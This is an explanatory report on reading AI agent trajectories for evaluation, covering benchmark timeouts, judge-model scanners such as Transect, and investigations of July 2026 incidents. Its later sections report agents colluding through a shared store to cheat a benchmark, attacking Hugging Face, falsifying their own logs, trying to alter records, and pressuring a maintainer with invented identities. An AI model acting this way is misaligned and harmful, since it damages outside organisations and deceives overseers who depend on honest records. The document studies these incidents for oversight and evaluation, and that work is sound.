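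The direct test is to run both models on all the tasks again, with the same scaffold and a much longer time limit. A second test would keep the usual limit but state it in the prompt. Both need several attempts per task, and their results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap closes with a longer limit | GPT-5.1 Codex was slower but no less able |
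| The gap closes when the prompt states the usual limit | It could have worked faster but did not know that it had to |
| The gap remains in both tests | It was often stuck, and the timeouts were a symptom |

The second test works only if agents can pace themselves. *AgentTime* (2026) studies this ability by removing benchmarks' own limits and measuring how closely agents keep to a requested duration.

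Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, extended Terminal-Bench's time limits for other models. This closed a 20-point gap between scaffolds running GPT-5.4 and reduced a 30-point gap to 5 points with GPT-5.4 mini. A time limit can therefore create a larger gap than the one between the two Codex models. However, these tests compared scaffolds running the same model, so they don't show how much of a gap between two models longer time limits would remove.

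In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed both the time and memory limits, which raised success rates by roughly 5 to 10% across models. GPT-5 Codex would probably benefit from more time too, so the gap would close only if its successor benefited considerably more.

Some failures may have been caused by defects in the tasks rather than by either model. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version used for the leaderboard that Transluce examined. In one task, the automatic check enforced a rule that was not in the instructions. A judge that compares a failed run with a successful one may blame the agent for breaking such a rule.

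Whether timeouts are separate from performance is also debatable. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of longer tasks, 79% of unresolved runs hit the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working. The paper treats efficient use of time as part of what the benchmark measures. A user who needs an answer within an hour would agree, but an agent that hasn't been told the limit is harder to fault for poor planning.

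### How often Docent's flags are right

Transluce was demonstrating its own product, though it published the runs so that others could repeat the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues provide an outside check, although they thank two members of Transluce's team for feedback. They applied Docent rubrics to 1,634 runs on three benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the judge, and analysed τ-bench separately.

Docent helped the researchers find a serious error in one τ-bench scaffold. The examples in its prompt included real test tasks, so its agents had seen some of the test in advance. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped the scaffold from their results.

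They also checked samples of Docent's flags by hand:

| Benchmark | What the judge looked for | Flags checked | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | Violated instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research papers) | The agent checks its results | 31 | 100% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Violated instructions | 36 | 94% |

These are good results, though the samples are small. Even for CORE-Bench, the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 89%.

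Correct flags can still give a misleading result if the rubric is badly designed. On AssistantBench, Docent found an "environmental barrier", such as a browser crash, in 56% of the failed runs but only 2% of the successful ones. Under the rubric, certain runs that ended without a final answer counted as having a barrier. Such runs can hardly succeed, so the definition produced much of this difference.

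Kapoor and colleagues did not measure how many cases the judge missed, because that is much harder with long trajectories. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 4% of runs and the judge finds half of these cases with no false alarms. Someone would then have to read an average of about 50 unflagged runs to find one missed case.

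## Reading one run of 13 million tokens: the UK AI Security Institute's Transect

Docent looks for patterns across many runs, but a single run can be too long for anyone to read. On 7 October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released Transect, an open-source package that turns an agent's trajectory into an interactive report. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the package on a run in which an agent and its sub-agents generated almost 13 million tokens while writing a machine-learning paper.

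### Why longer runs are harder to judge

Pilditch and colleagues call the range of things that evaluators can reliably infer from an evaluation its "observability envelope". This includes what the agent can do, how dependably it does it and where it fails. They argue that the envelope is narrowing for four reasons:

- A final score hides abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to cheat.
- Reading hundreds of pages takes subject experts, who don't become more numerous as runs get longer.
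- Long runs are expensive, so evaluators can afford few repeats and luck has more influence on the results.
- The result depends on the scaffold and the set-up as well as on the model, and their effects are hard to separate.

A longer trajectory contains more evidence about an agent, so the argument is about how much of that evidence evaluators can read and check. Pilditch and colleagues don't measure how much this narrows.

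Transect addresses the first two problems. It can also help with the fourth, for example by showing where missing permissions held up the agent. It can't make up for a lack of repeated runs.

### From a log to a report

Transect builds on Inspect Scout, an open-source library for searching trajectories with small programs called scanners. The AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends such searches for finding out why agents fail as well as how often. Transect runs several scanners on the same trajectory and lines up their results in five stages:

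1. **Ingest.** Transect reads logs from Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, or from OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It numbers the model outputs, and each output counts as one turn.
2. **Select.** The analyst picks a task and one or more attempts at it.
3. **Scan.** The scanners go through the selected attempts.
4. **Store.** Transect collects their results in tables, which analysts can also export.
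5. **Render.** It draws a timeline from the tables and links each label or event to the turn it came from.

If the analyst doesn't choose an attempt, Transect takes the earliest successful one. For an agent that succeeded once in ten attempts, the report would show its least typical run. The timeline can also mislead, because it shows the order of the turns but not their duration. An experiment that ran for nine hours can take up as little space as a command that lists files.

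Below the timeline, each phase of the run has a card with excerpts from the trajectory, plus a headline and short summary written by a language model. Pilditch and colleagues did not test the report with reviewers, so nobody knows how much reading time it saves or which problems its readers miss. Readers have particular reason to be cautious about the summaries, because the new display in the Magentic-UI studies made users more confident without helping them catch more errors.

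### Recorded facts and a judge's opinions

Transect uses two kinds of scanner, which go wrong in different ways:

| | Structural scanner | Judged scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Extracts what the log recorded | Asks a judge model to classify behaviour |
| Examples | Tokens per turn, context compactions, messages from the human operator | What the agent was doing, what kind of job a sub-agent had |
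| Typical error | The log omits an event, or the program misreads it | The judge misunderstands the text or the category |

A structural scanner sometimes has to infer an event. If the context suddenly shrinks but the log doesn't record a compaction, Transect marks a probable compaction and keeps it separate from the recorded ones.

Judged scanners need a list of categories, which the analyst writes in a file called a Spec. One Spec serves a whole family of evaluations, such as all those in which agents do AI research, so that analysts can compare runs by the same definitions. A shortened example in an invented layout might be:

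```
family      AI research
context     The agent must answer a research question and write a paper.
activities  Hypothesising: proposes a new mechanism, approach or explanation
            Debugging: repairs broken code
sub-agents  citation checker, writer, reviewer
```

The Spec is a codebook for a judge model. The analyst can have a coding assistant draft it and list questions for subject experts, such as where planning an experiment ends and running it begins. The judge model is a separate setting, so the analyst can change it and keep the definitions. Transect's built-in scanners also add the answer "none of the above", because the judge would otherwise have to put unfamiliar behaviour into one of the defined categories.

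The built-in scanner for sub-agents normally reads only the instructions the orchestrator gave them. So a sub-agent told to survey the literature would still count as a literature sub-agent even if it spent its whole run debugging.

### An agent writes a paper

The demonstration uses a shadow evaluation. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method to test agents on research without a known answer. An agent receives the central question of a paper that researchers have finished but not made public. It must write its own paper on that question, and those researchers grade the result.

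The agent's task concerned models that classify the rows of a table after seeing some labelled examples. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to find a way to detect differences that reduce accuracy without raising false alarms about harmless ones, and without the correct labels for the new data.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Its orchestrator produced 580 outputs and launched 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the tokens. The orchestrator's context was compacted eight times. A human operator, who could solve technical problems but did not direct the research, sent 57 messages. Kirgis and colleagues report that a human author gave the lowest possible grade to a paper on the same question, but that paper came from a run with the later Opus 4.8, so the grade doesn't apply to this run.

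Transect's timeline shows that the agent spent a long opening stretch exploring its environment and sorting out permissions, with frequent help from the operator. It did most of its early literature reading after that. In the middle of the run, it alternated between building tests, running its detector and trying to prove it wrong. In the last part, it drafted, reviewed and redrafted the manuscript, using sub-agents for writing, citations and reviews.

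Pilditch and colleagues also counted how often the agent started a new phase of activity soon after an operator's message. It did so within three steps for 18 of the 57 messages (32%) and within ten steps for 28. They warn that these counts don't show cause and effect. The counts don't even suggest that the messages redirected the agent. The run had 129 phases, so a new one began about every four or five outputs. If the phases had begun at random points, about half of the messages would have had a new one within three steps. Many of the messages may have come during the long opening stretch, when the agent stuck to one kind of work, which would explain the lower figure.

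### Two hypotheses in 580 outputs

To see what kind of research the agent did, Pilditch and colleagues had a judge model give each of the orchestrator's outputs one label for its main activity. The list had ten research activities and "Other". Some of the results were:

| Activity | Definition in brief | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | Reassesses progress or strategy | 56 |
| Evidence interpretation | Says what a result means scientifically | 27 |
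| Hypothesising | Proposes a new mechanism, approach or explanation | 2 |
| Analysis design | Chooses the statistics for interpreting the evidence | 0 |

In both outputs labelled as hypothesising, the orchestrator planned to derive theoretical results for a detector it had already proposed, and gave the work to a sub-agent. So even this label doesn't show when the orchestrator first thought of the detector.

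It is possible that the agent rarely formed new ideas. But the method could also produce a low count for an agent that had plenty of them, because each output gets only one label. Consider this invented output:

> The detector missed the harmful change. Perhaps the model's attention spreads out when several columns change together. I will test this on two more datasets.

The first sentence reports a result, the second proposes an explanation and the third plans an experiment. A judge that must choose one label could reasonably choose "Experiment design", and the hypothesis would not be counted. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner may miss activities that are spread out or secondary, and call a missing label only weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

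The count also leaves out the sub-agents' own outputs. If a sub-agent came up with an explanation while running an experiment, the orchestrator's output that launched the sub-agent might contain only the instruction "run the experiment".

In the graded run on the same question, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agent considered six distinct approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, which is another reason to doubt the figure of two. The human authors found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The two runs used different models, so the earlier agent may have had fewer ideas. Still, anyone using the figure should first have people read the outputs for ideas that the judge missed.

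### Five judgements make ten pairs

Because a judge model's answers can vary, Transect lets an analyst query one model several times or several models once each. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label every output five times and used the most frequent label. Each time, they gave the model the full text of the output and its tool calls, plus up to three outputs on either side.

A grey strip on the timeline shows how much the five judgements differed. Five judgements form ten pairs, and the strip shows the share of pairs in which the two labels differ:

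| How the five judgements split | Pairs that agree | Pairs that differ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3–2 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 3–1–1 | 3 | 7 | 0.7 |
| All different | 0 | 10 | 1 |

One dissenting judgement out of five produces a score of 0.4, which may alarm a reader who expects 0.2. Transect's reliability audit also reports the share of votes for the winning label, which is 0.8 for the same split, so readers need to know which figure they are looking at.

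All five judgements agreed for 474 of the 580 outputs, or 81.7%. "Reflecting" and "Evidence interpretation" were among the less stable labels, which is understandable because an agent often rethinks its strategy while discussing a result.

Unanimous labels can still be wrong. If the judge always labels the invented output above as experiment design, the vote will be 5–0 and the strip will show no disagreement, even though the output contains a hypothesis. The judge was also the same model as the agent, Opus 4.7. If that model tends to describe guesses as plans, it may also tend to mistake them for plans when it reads them. A different judge model might avoid this.

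Voting can make an undercount worse. Suppose the judge calls such a mixed output "Hypothesising" 30% of the time and "Experiment design" 70% of the time. With five independent judgements, "Hypothesising" wins the vote only about 16% of the time. Only one or two of ten such outputs would then get that label, though all ten contain a hypothesis. The five judgements would differ on about eight of the ten, so a reviewer who opened the stored votes could find many of the missing hypotheses. An easy first check would be to count how many of the 580 outputs received at least one vote for "Hypothesising".

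Transect can also use a verifier model to review labels with low confidence or little agreement, and a small random sample of the others. The verifier receives the original label before it produces its own, so anchoring is a risk here too.

Measuring accuracy would require labels from people who haven't seen the judge's answers, and Pilditch and colleagues collected none. At two minutes per output, one person could label all 580 outputs from this run in about 19 hours, and a second person's labels would show how far experts agree on what counts as a hypothesis. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to inspect agents "themselves require evaluation".

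### Three quarters of the tokens

A second set of labels marked the stages of this particular project, such as thinking of a solution, building a benchmark and writing the manuscript. Pilditch and colleagues used these labels to work out how many tokens the agent had used in each stage.

This breakdown has a different total from the 13 million generated tokens. It counts 14.5 million "new-work" tokens, which also include new text that the models read. Counting the repeated chat history at every call would make late steps look enormous. Providers usually keep such repeated text in a cache, so Transect can leave out what a call merely reads from there:

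new work = input outside the cache + output + text newly written to the cache

The last term can't exceed the growth of the context since that agent's previous call. In this invented example, the first call receives 1,000 tokens and the second adds the agent's first reply and a tool result of 300 tokens:

| Call | Read from cache | Written to cache | Output | New work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
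| 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 600 |

The models generated 300 tokens but did 1,800 tokens of new work by this measure. The 200 tokens of the first reply count twice, when the model writes them and when they enter the context of the second call. The measure is useful for comparing activities, but it doesn't show how much text the models wrote or how much the run cost.

The new-work tokens were distributed as follows:

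| Activity | New-work tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Thinking of a solution | 22,000 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | about 1.6 million | 11% |

Reviewing and writing took about three quarters of the total tokens, nearly all of them used by sub-agents. Sub-agents working on citations used about 5 million tokens, many of them during drafting and review. This suggests that the agent searched the literature mainly to support a paper it was already writing.

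These figures depend on the judge's labels, so they don't independently confirm that the agent had few ideas. If the judge overlooked an idea in an output about an experiment, the idea's tokens were counted towards the experiment. A sub-agent's tokens also count towards whatever the orchestrator was doing when it launched the sub-agent. A good idea may take only a few hundred tokens to write down, whereas reviewing a manuscript even once means reading all of it.

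The large share for reviewing is harder to dismiss, because no plausible correction would move most of the 10.7 million tokens to other work. The reason for it is still unclear. The agent may have preferred work with a clear next step, or the task may have pushed it towards revision by requiring a paper that the agent itself judged worthy of acceptance.

Pilditch and colleagues suggest testing such explanations by changing the set-up, for example by making the agent compare several ideas before it starts writing. Kirgis and colleagues had already tried a similar rule, which stopped their agents from writing for 48 hours unless a sub-agent judged that they had explored enough. But in the run on their other research question, the agent settled on a method after five hours, so a rule like this may need a stricter check than another copy of the model.

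### Following a draft from one sub-agent to the next

With 79 sub-agents, a reader also has to find out who used whose work. Pilditch and colleagues wrote a structural scanner to find files that one session (a separately logged conversation or task) wrote and another later read. It found 922 cases among 131 sessions, which included scheduled tasks and the operator's chat as well as the sub-agents. Two thirds of the cases involved the folder that held the paper.

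Someone reviewing the run can use these links to follow a piece of criticism. In one case, a sub-agent received instructions to fix five major and four minor presentation problems, then opened the third review of the manuscript. The link shows that the sub-agent read the review, but the person has to look at its edits to learn whether it fixed the problems.

The scanner is a prototype with large gaps. Pilditch and colleagues tried to label the purpose of every access, such as responding to a review, but 558 of the 922 remained unclear. The scanner also misses information that agents passed in direct messages and files that they opened through some shell commands.

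For the finished paper, there was an outside standard. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the references in three public registries of scholarly works, and did the same for the human authors' paper on the same question:

| | Agent's paper | Human authors' paper |
|---|---|---|
| Verified in a registry | 20 | 60 |
| Title match only | 8 | 5 |
| Not confirmed | 18 | 4 |
| **All references** | **46** | **69** |

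A reference missing from the registries may still be real. It could be a web page, a very recent work, or a work whose title the agent garbled. But someone would have to check 18 of the agent's 46 references by hand, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. This is among the most useful results of the case study because it doesn't depend on a judge model's assessment of what the agent was doing.

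The two papers shared only 13 references, and the works cited in the human paper cited one another more often. The agent may have missed an established line of research. Evaluators could test whether this mattered by giving an agent the human paper's references and seeing whether its ideas changed.

### How many analyses could the analyst have run?

Pilditch and colleagues worry that judge models give analysts too much freedom. An analyst chooses the judge, the definitions, the unit to label (an output, a tool call or a whole phase) and the statistics to calculate from those labels. With two reasonable options for each choice, there are 16 possible analyses. Someone who tries several and publishes the most striking one may, without intending to deceive, report a pattern that the other analyses would not support.

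The definitions in the case study show how easily this can happen. "Falsification" covers only tests for which the agent said in advance what result would prove it wrong. Without this condition, an analyst would probably count more tests, and the agent would look more rigorous. A new explanation for a surprising result fits both "Hypothesising" and "Evidence interpretation". A rule that gave priority to "Hypothesising" might raise its count from two to a much larger number.

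Transect makes these choices visible. In the case study, it stored the prompts, inputs and judge's responses behind each label. Another researcher can use these records to rebuild the tables without paying for new model calls, or change one setting and see whether the result holds. In the post announcing the tool, *Transect* (2026), the AI Security Institute advises reviewers to check both the passages that support a label and how the analysis produced it.

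Transect can also test whether the names of the categories influence the judge's labels. It replaces a name such as "Hypothesising" with a neutral code and keeps the definition. If the labels then change more than they do between ordinary repeats, the judge may have relied too much on the word's usual meaning and too little on the definition. The analyst has to make sure that each repeat produces new answers, because by default Transect can reuse saved answers from an earlier analysis, which would make the judge look perfectly consistent.

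But good records of a published analysis don't show how many other analyses the analyst tried and discarded. Pilditch and colleagues advise analysts to finalise the categories before comparing runs, and to test them on trajectories that weren't used to write them. Transect doesn't enforce either rule. An analyst can read a run, write categories that suit it and then present the result as if the categories had come first. Publishing a dated copy of the Spec before the run would rule this out.

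## Reconstructing an incident from trajectories: the METR and Redwood investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident that involved hundreds of agents. After such an incident, investigators first have to find out which trajectories matter and whether they have them all, whereas an analyst who uses Transect already knows which run to open. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

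In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to message one another through a shared software store. About 90% of these ran on an internal OpenAI model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 8 and 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in the store, many about ways to cheat on the benchmark. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got deep into its internal systems before the company locked them out on 13 July.

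### Finding the right trajectories

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data from its staff. During the first visit they received about 285 trajectories, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face.

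To estimate how much was missing from their trajectories, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and searched the trajectories for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the trajectories covered roughly 30% of the activity. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, it would have missed most of what happened.

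For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. This brought the total to about 1,300 trajectories. The investigators then traced another 100 random messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that produced the message | 93 |
| Found the probable author, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

In most of the six cases, the trajectory ended too early or lost a section when the agent's computing environment was reset. The investigators concluded that they had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97%.

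This estimate covers only one message board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without mentioning the board would not appear in the sample or in OpenAI's search results. The investigators found agents that exchanged information elsewhere, and they believe this was a small share of the total. But they judged this from the same 1,300 trajectories, which would not include agents that used only other channels.

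### What three people could read

Many of the trajectories ran to several million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens of ordinary text. Three people reading for 12 hours a day on all six days would finish about four trajectories of one million tokens each.

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of model use for free. The model read the full set twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. It listed the relevant passages, each with an explanation and an importance rating from 1 to 5. An agent running on the same model then read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report.

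The investigators themselves read many of the board's messages and parts of many trajectories, mostly parts that the model had picked out. They also had agents build a viewer that marked key events. They checked their interpretations in several ways:

- They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, because a message was often incomprehensible without the reasoning around it.
- They estimated when each action took place from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Where such moments were rare, an estimate could be hours off.
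- They questioned nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and the origin of the data.

Redwood Research's web edition of the report (2026) shows part of this work in an interactive chart with one line per agent. Each line changes colour when the agent discovers the board, when it first posts there and when it joins the attack. Readers can see at a glance that the agents joined within a few hours of one another. But the chart depends on the estimated times, and the count of about 700 attackers comes from the model's labels.

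Those labels needed more checking than three people could give them. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from some scans. An early version of one chart was missing a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. An agent also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of trajectories.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One of the attackers had used stolen login details to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it replied that the first summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

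The model used for the scans had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was deliberately misleading them, though they did not catch it in a specific lie. Running the same scans with another developer's model would have shown which findings depended on using this model.

### Why the agents attacked

Neither a benchmark score nor a security alert could explain why a test of hacking skills turned into an attack on an outside company. The trajectories suggest a stranger reason than the obvious guess, which is that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

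Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. They didn't trust this shortcut, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge model to inspect their trajectories and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scoring worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had set up no such inspection, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

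The evidence for this motive comes partly from a scan of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model could give each agent several motives:

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' trajectories | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
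| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two rows overlap heavily. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both motives, so the table alone can't show that the scorer mattered more than the solutions. The investigators based that comparison on a second judgement, in which the model picked each agent's main motive. It chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or trajectories for about 30. The investigators warn that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they did not inspect the labels carefully. A stored trajectory from a successful run could serve both purposes, since it might contain a solution and show how the scorer had treated it.

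The agents also read one another's messages. If a few of them explained on the board why Hugging Face was worth attacking, others may have repeated the explanation in their own reasoning. The 97 agents in the first row are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

The agents' behaviour before the attack is more convincing evidence. From the evening of 9 July, most of the activity on the board was about ways to deceive the scorer. Agents that kept working on this when they could already produce the answers were probably worried about the scorer.

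Reading the trajectories also showed that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A scan of all the trajectories found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did. Some wrote that they saw no way to report anything. These findings suggest two simple precautions for developers that would not have been obvious from an intrusion alert: checking that every task can be solved, and giving agents a way to report problems.

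### How far to trust written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can be incomplete, even though the agent writes it before acting and so can't be making up an excuse afterwards. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning. Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings as well as its text.

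The investigators' scans found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, but a scan of written reasoning can't find a motive that an agent never wrote down. Training that rewards good-looking reasoning would make the text even less reliable. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning, which is some reason to take these agents' written reasoning seriously.

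A written intention also doesn't prove that an action followed. The report quotes an agent that decided, after some hesitation, to ruin its own chance of passing so that others could learn from the experiment. The investigators added this example after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not confirm that the agent acted on the decision.

The best test of a motive would be an experiment like those in AGDebugger. In a sealed environment, researchers could tell half the agents that nobody would check how they got their answers. If far fewer of those agents then tried to attack outside systems, fear of the scorer would be a likely cause. The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed access to it, including for its own researchers.

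### When the log itself is wrong

The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 trajectories, about 7% of the set, though every case they found was a small test. A viewer would display a false entry exactly like a true one, and a judge model would label it with the same confidence.

The remedy is a second record that the agent can't change. In the bridge run, this could be a separate copy of notes.txt. For the investigators, it was the message board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from parts missing from the posting agent's trajectory, and without the board nobody would have known they existed.

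The board was also an imperfect record. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or change messages. They saw no attempt succeed, but they can't rule out that one did. Records kept by another organisation, such as Hugging Face's logs, are safer from tampering, because an agent that controls one company's system may have no access to the other's.

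### Searching old runs after a new discovery

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a second incident in the same month through an independent record. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff opened the trajectory and soon found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project.

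The institute stopped the test and reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading. In ten of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a project's maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused. The network alert had led staff to one run, and they found the others only through the review.

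AISI is now auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Reviewers can have a lot to read even after a scanner has narrowed the search. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 runs, ten of which contain a serious unauthorised action. If a scanner finds nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs, people would have to check about 109 runs. NeuralTrust, a security company, says the 122 runs from July contain more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. At that length, the 109 flagged runs would contain almost 190,000 messages.

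A search of old runs also depends on how long developers arranged beforehand to keep the trajectories. Cloudflare's logging service, for example, deletes them after seven days at most. Even when the trajectories are available, a scan can miss misbehaviour if it is too general. The investigators at OpenAI ran a general scan for deception that missed the falsified records, and they found most of these only after writing a scan specifically for them.

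Even a complete trajectory may not show what an agent understood. AISI reports mixed evidence on whether its agents knew they were dealing with real people or thought everything was part of the exercise. The remedy depends on which is true, since clearer information about the test would help a confused agent but might not stop one that knew what it was doing.

### What outside investigators need

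The questions that outsiders can answer depend on what a company lets them see. The OpenAI case shows how uneven this access can be:

| Question | Access needed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and what reasons did they write down? | Full trajectories | About 1,300, with the original reasoning |
| Are any trajectories missing? | A second record to sample from | The message board |
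| Would the agents have acted differently in other conditions? | Use of the model | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| How did the model come to behave like this? | Training records | Outside the agreed scope |
| Had this happened before, and did it continue? | Trajectories from other dates | Almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July |

Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI had set the dates, limited the work to seven questions and kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. It also decides whether to invite the same investigators again. Some critics wanted investigators to have the powers of plane crash investigators, by law if companies refuse. Others thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they couldn't examine how the agents began to cooperate.

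The investigators answer some of these objections in the report. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models. This is METR's usual practice, and Anthropic and xAI have also given it access and tokens. The investigators state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected their judgement while they drafted the report and negotiated the redactions, but they stand by their findings.

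That admission is a better reason for caution than the free model use. Readers can't check most of the quotations either, because OpenAI allowed only thirty original excerpts of reasoning, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. Their statement about redactions also doesn't cover the questions that OpenAI had ruled out from the start. But the investigation was probably not just for show, because the investigators showed that OpenAI's first selection was badly incomplete, obtained a much better one and published the whole episode.

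Companies have agreed to looser terms before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. AISI also intends to have METR review its July incident, and the two are still working out the scope. It would help if they agreed in advance on how the reviewers will select trajectories and test whether any are missing, since at OpenAI this took two of the three visits.
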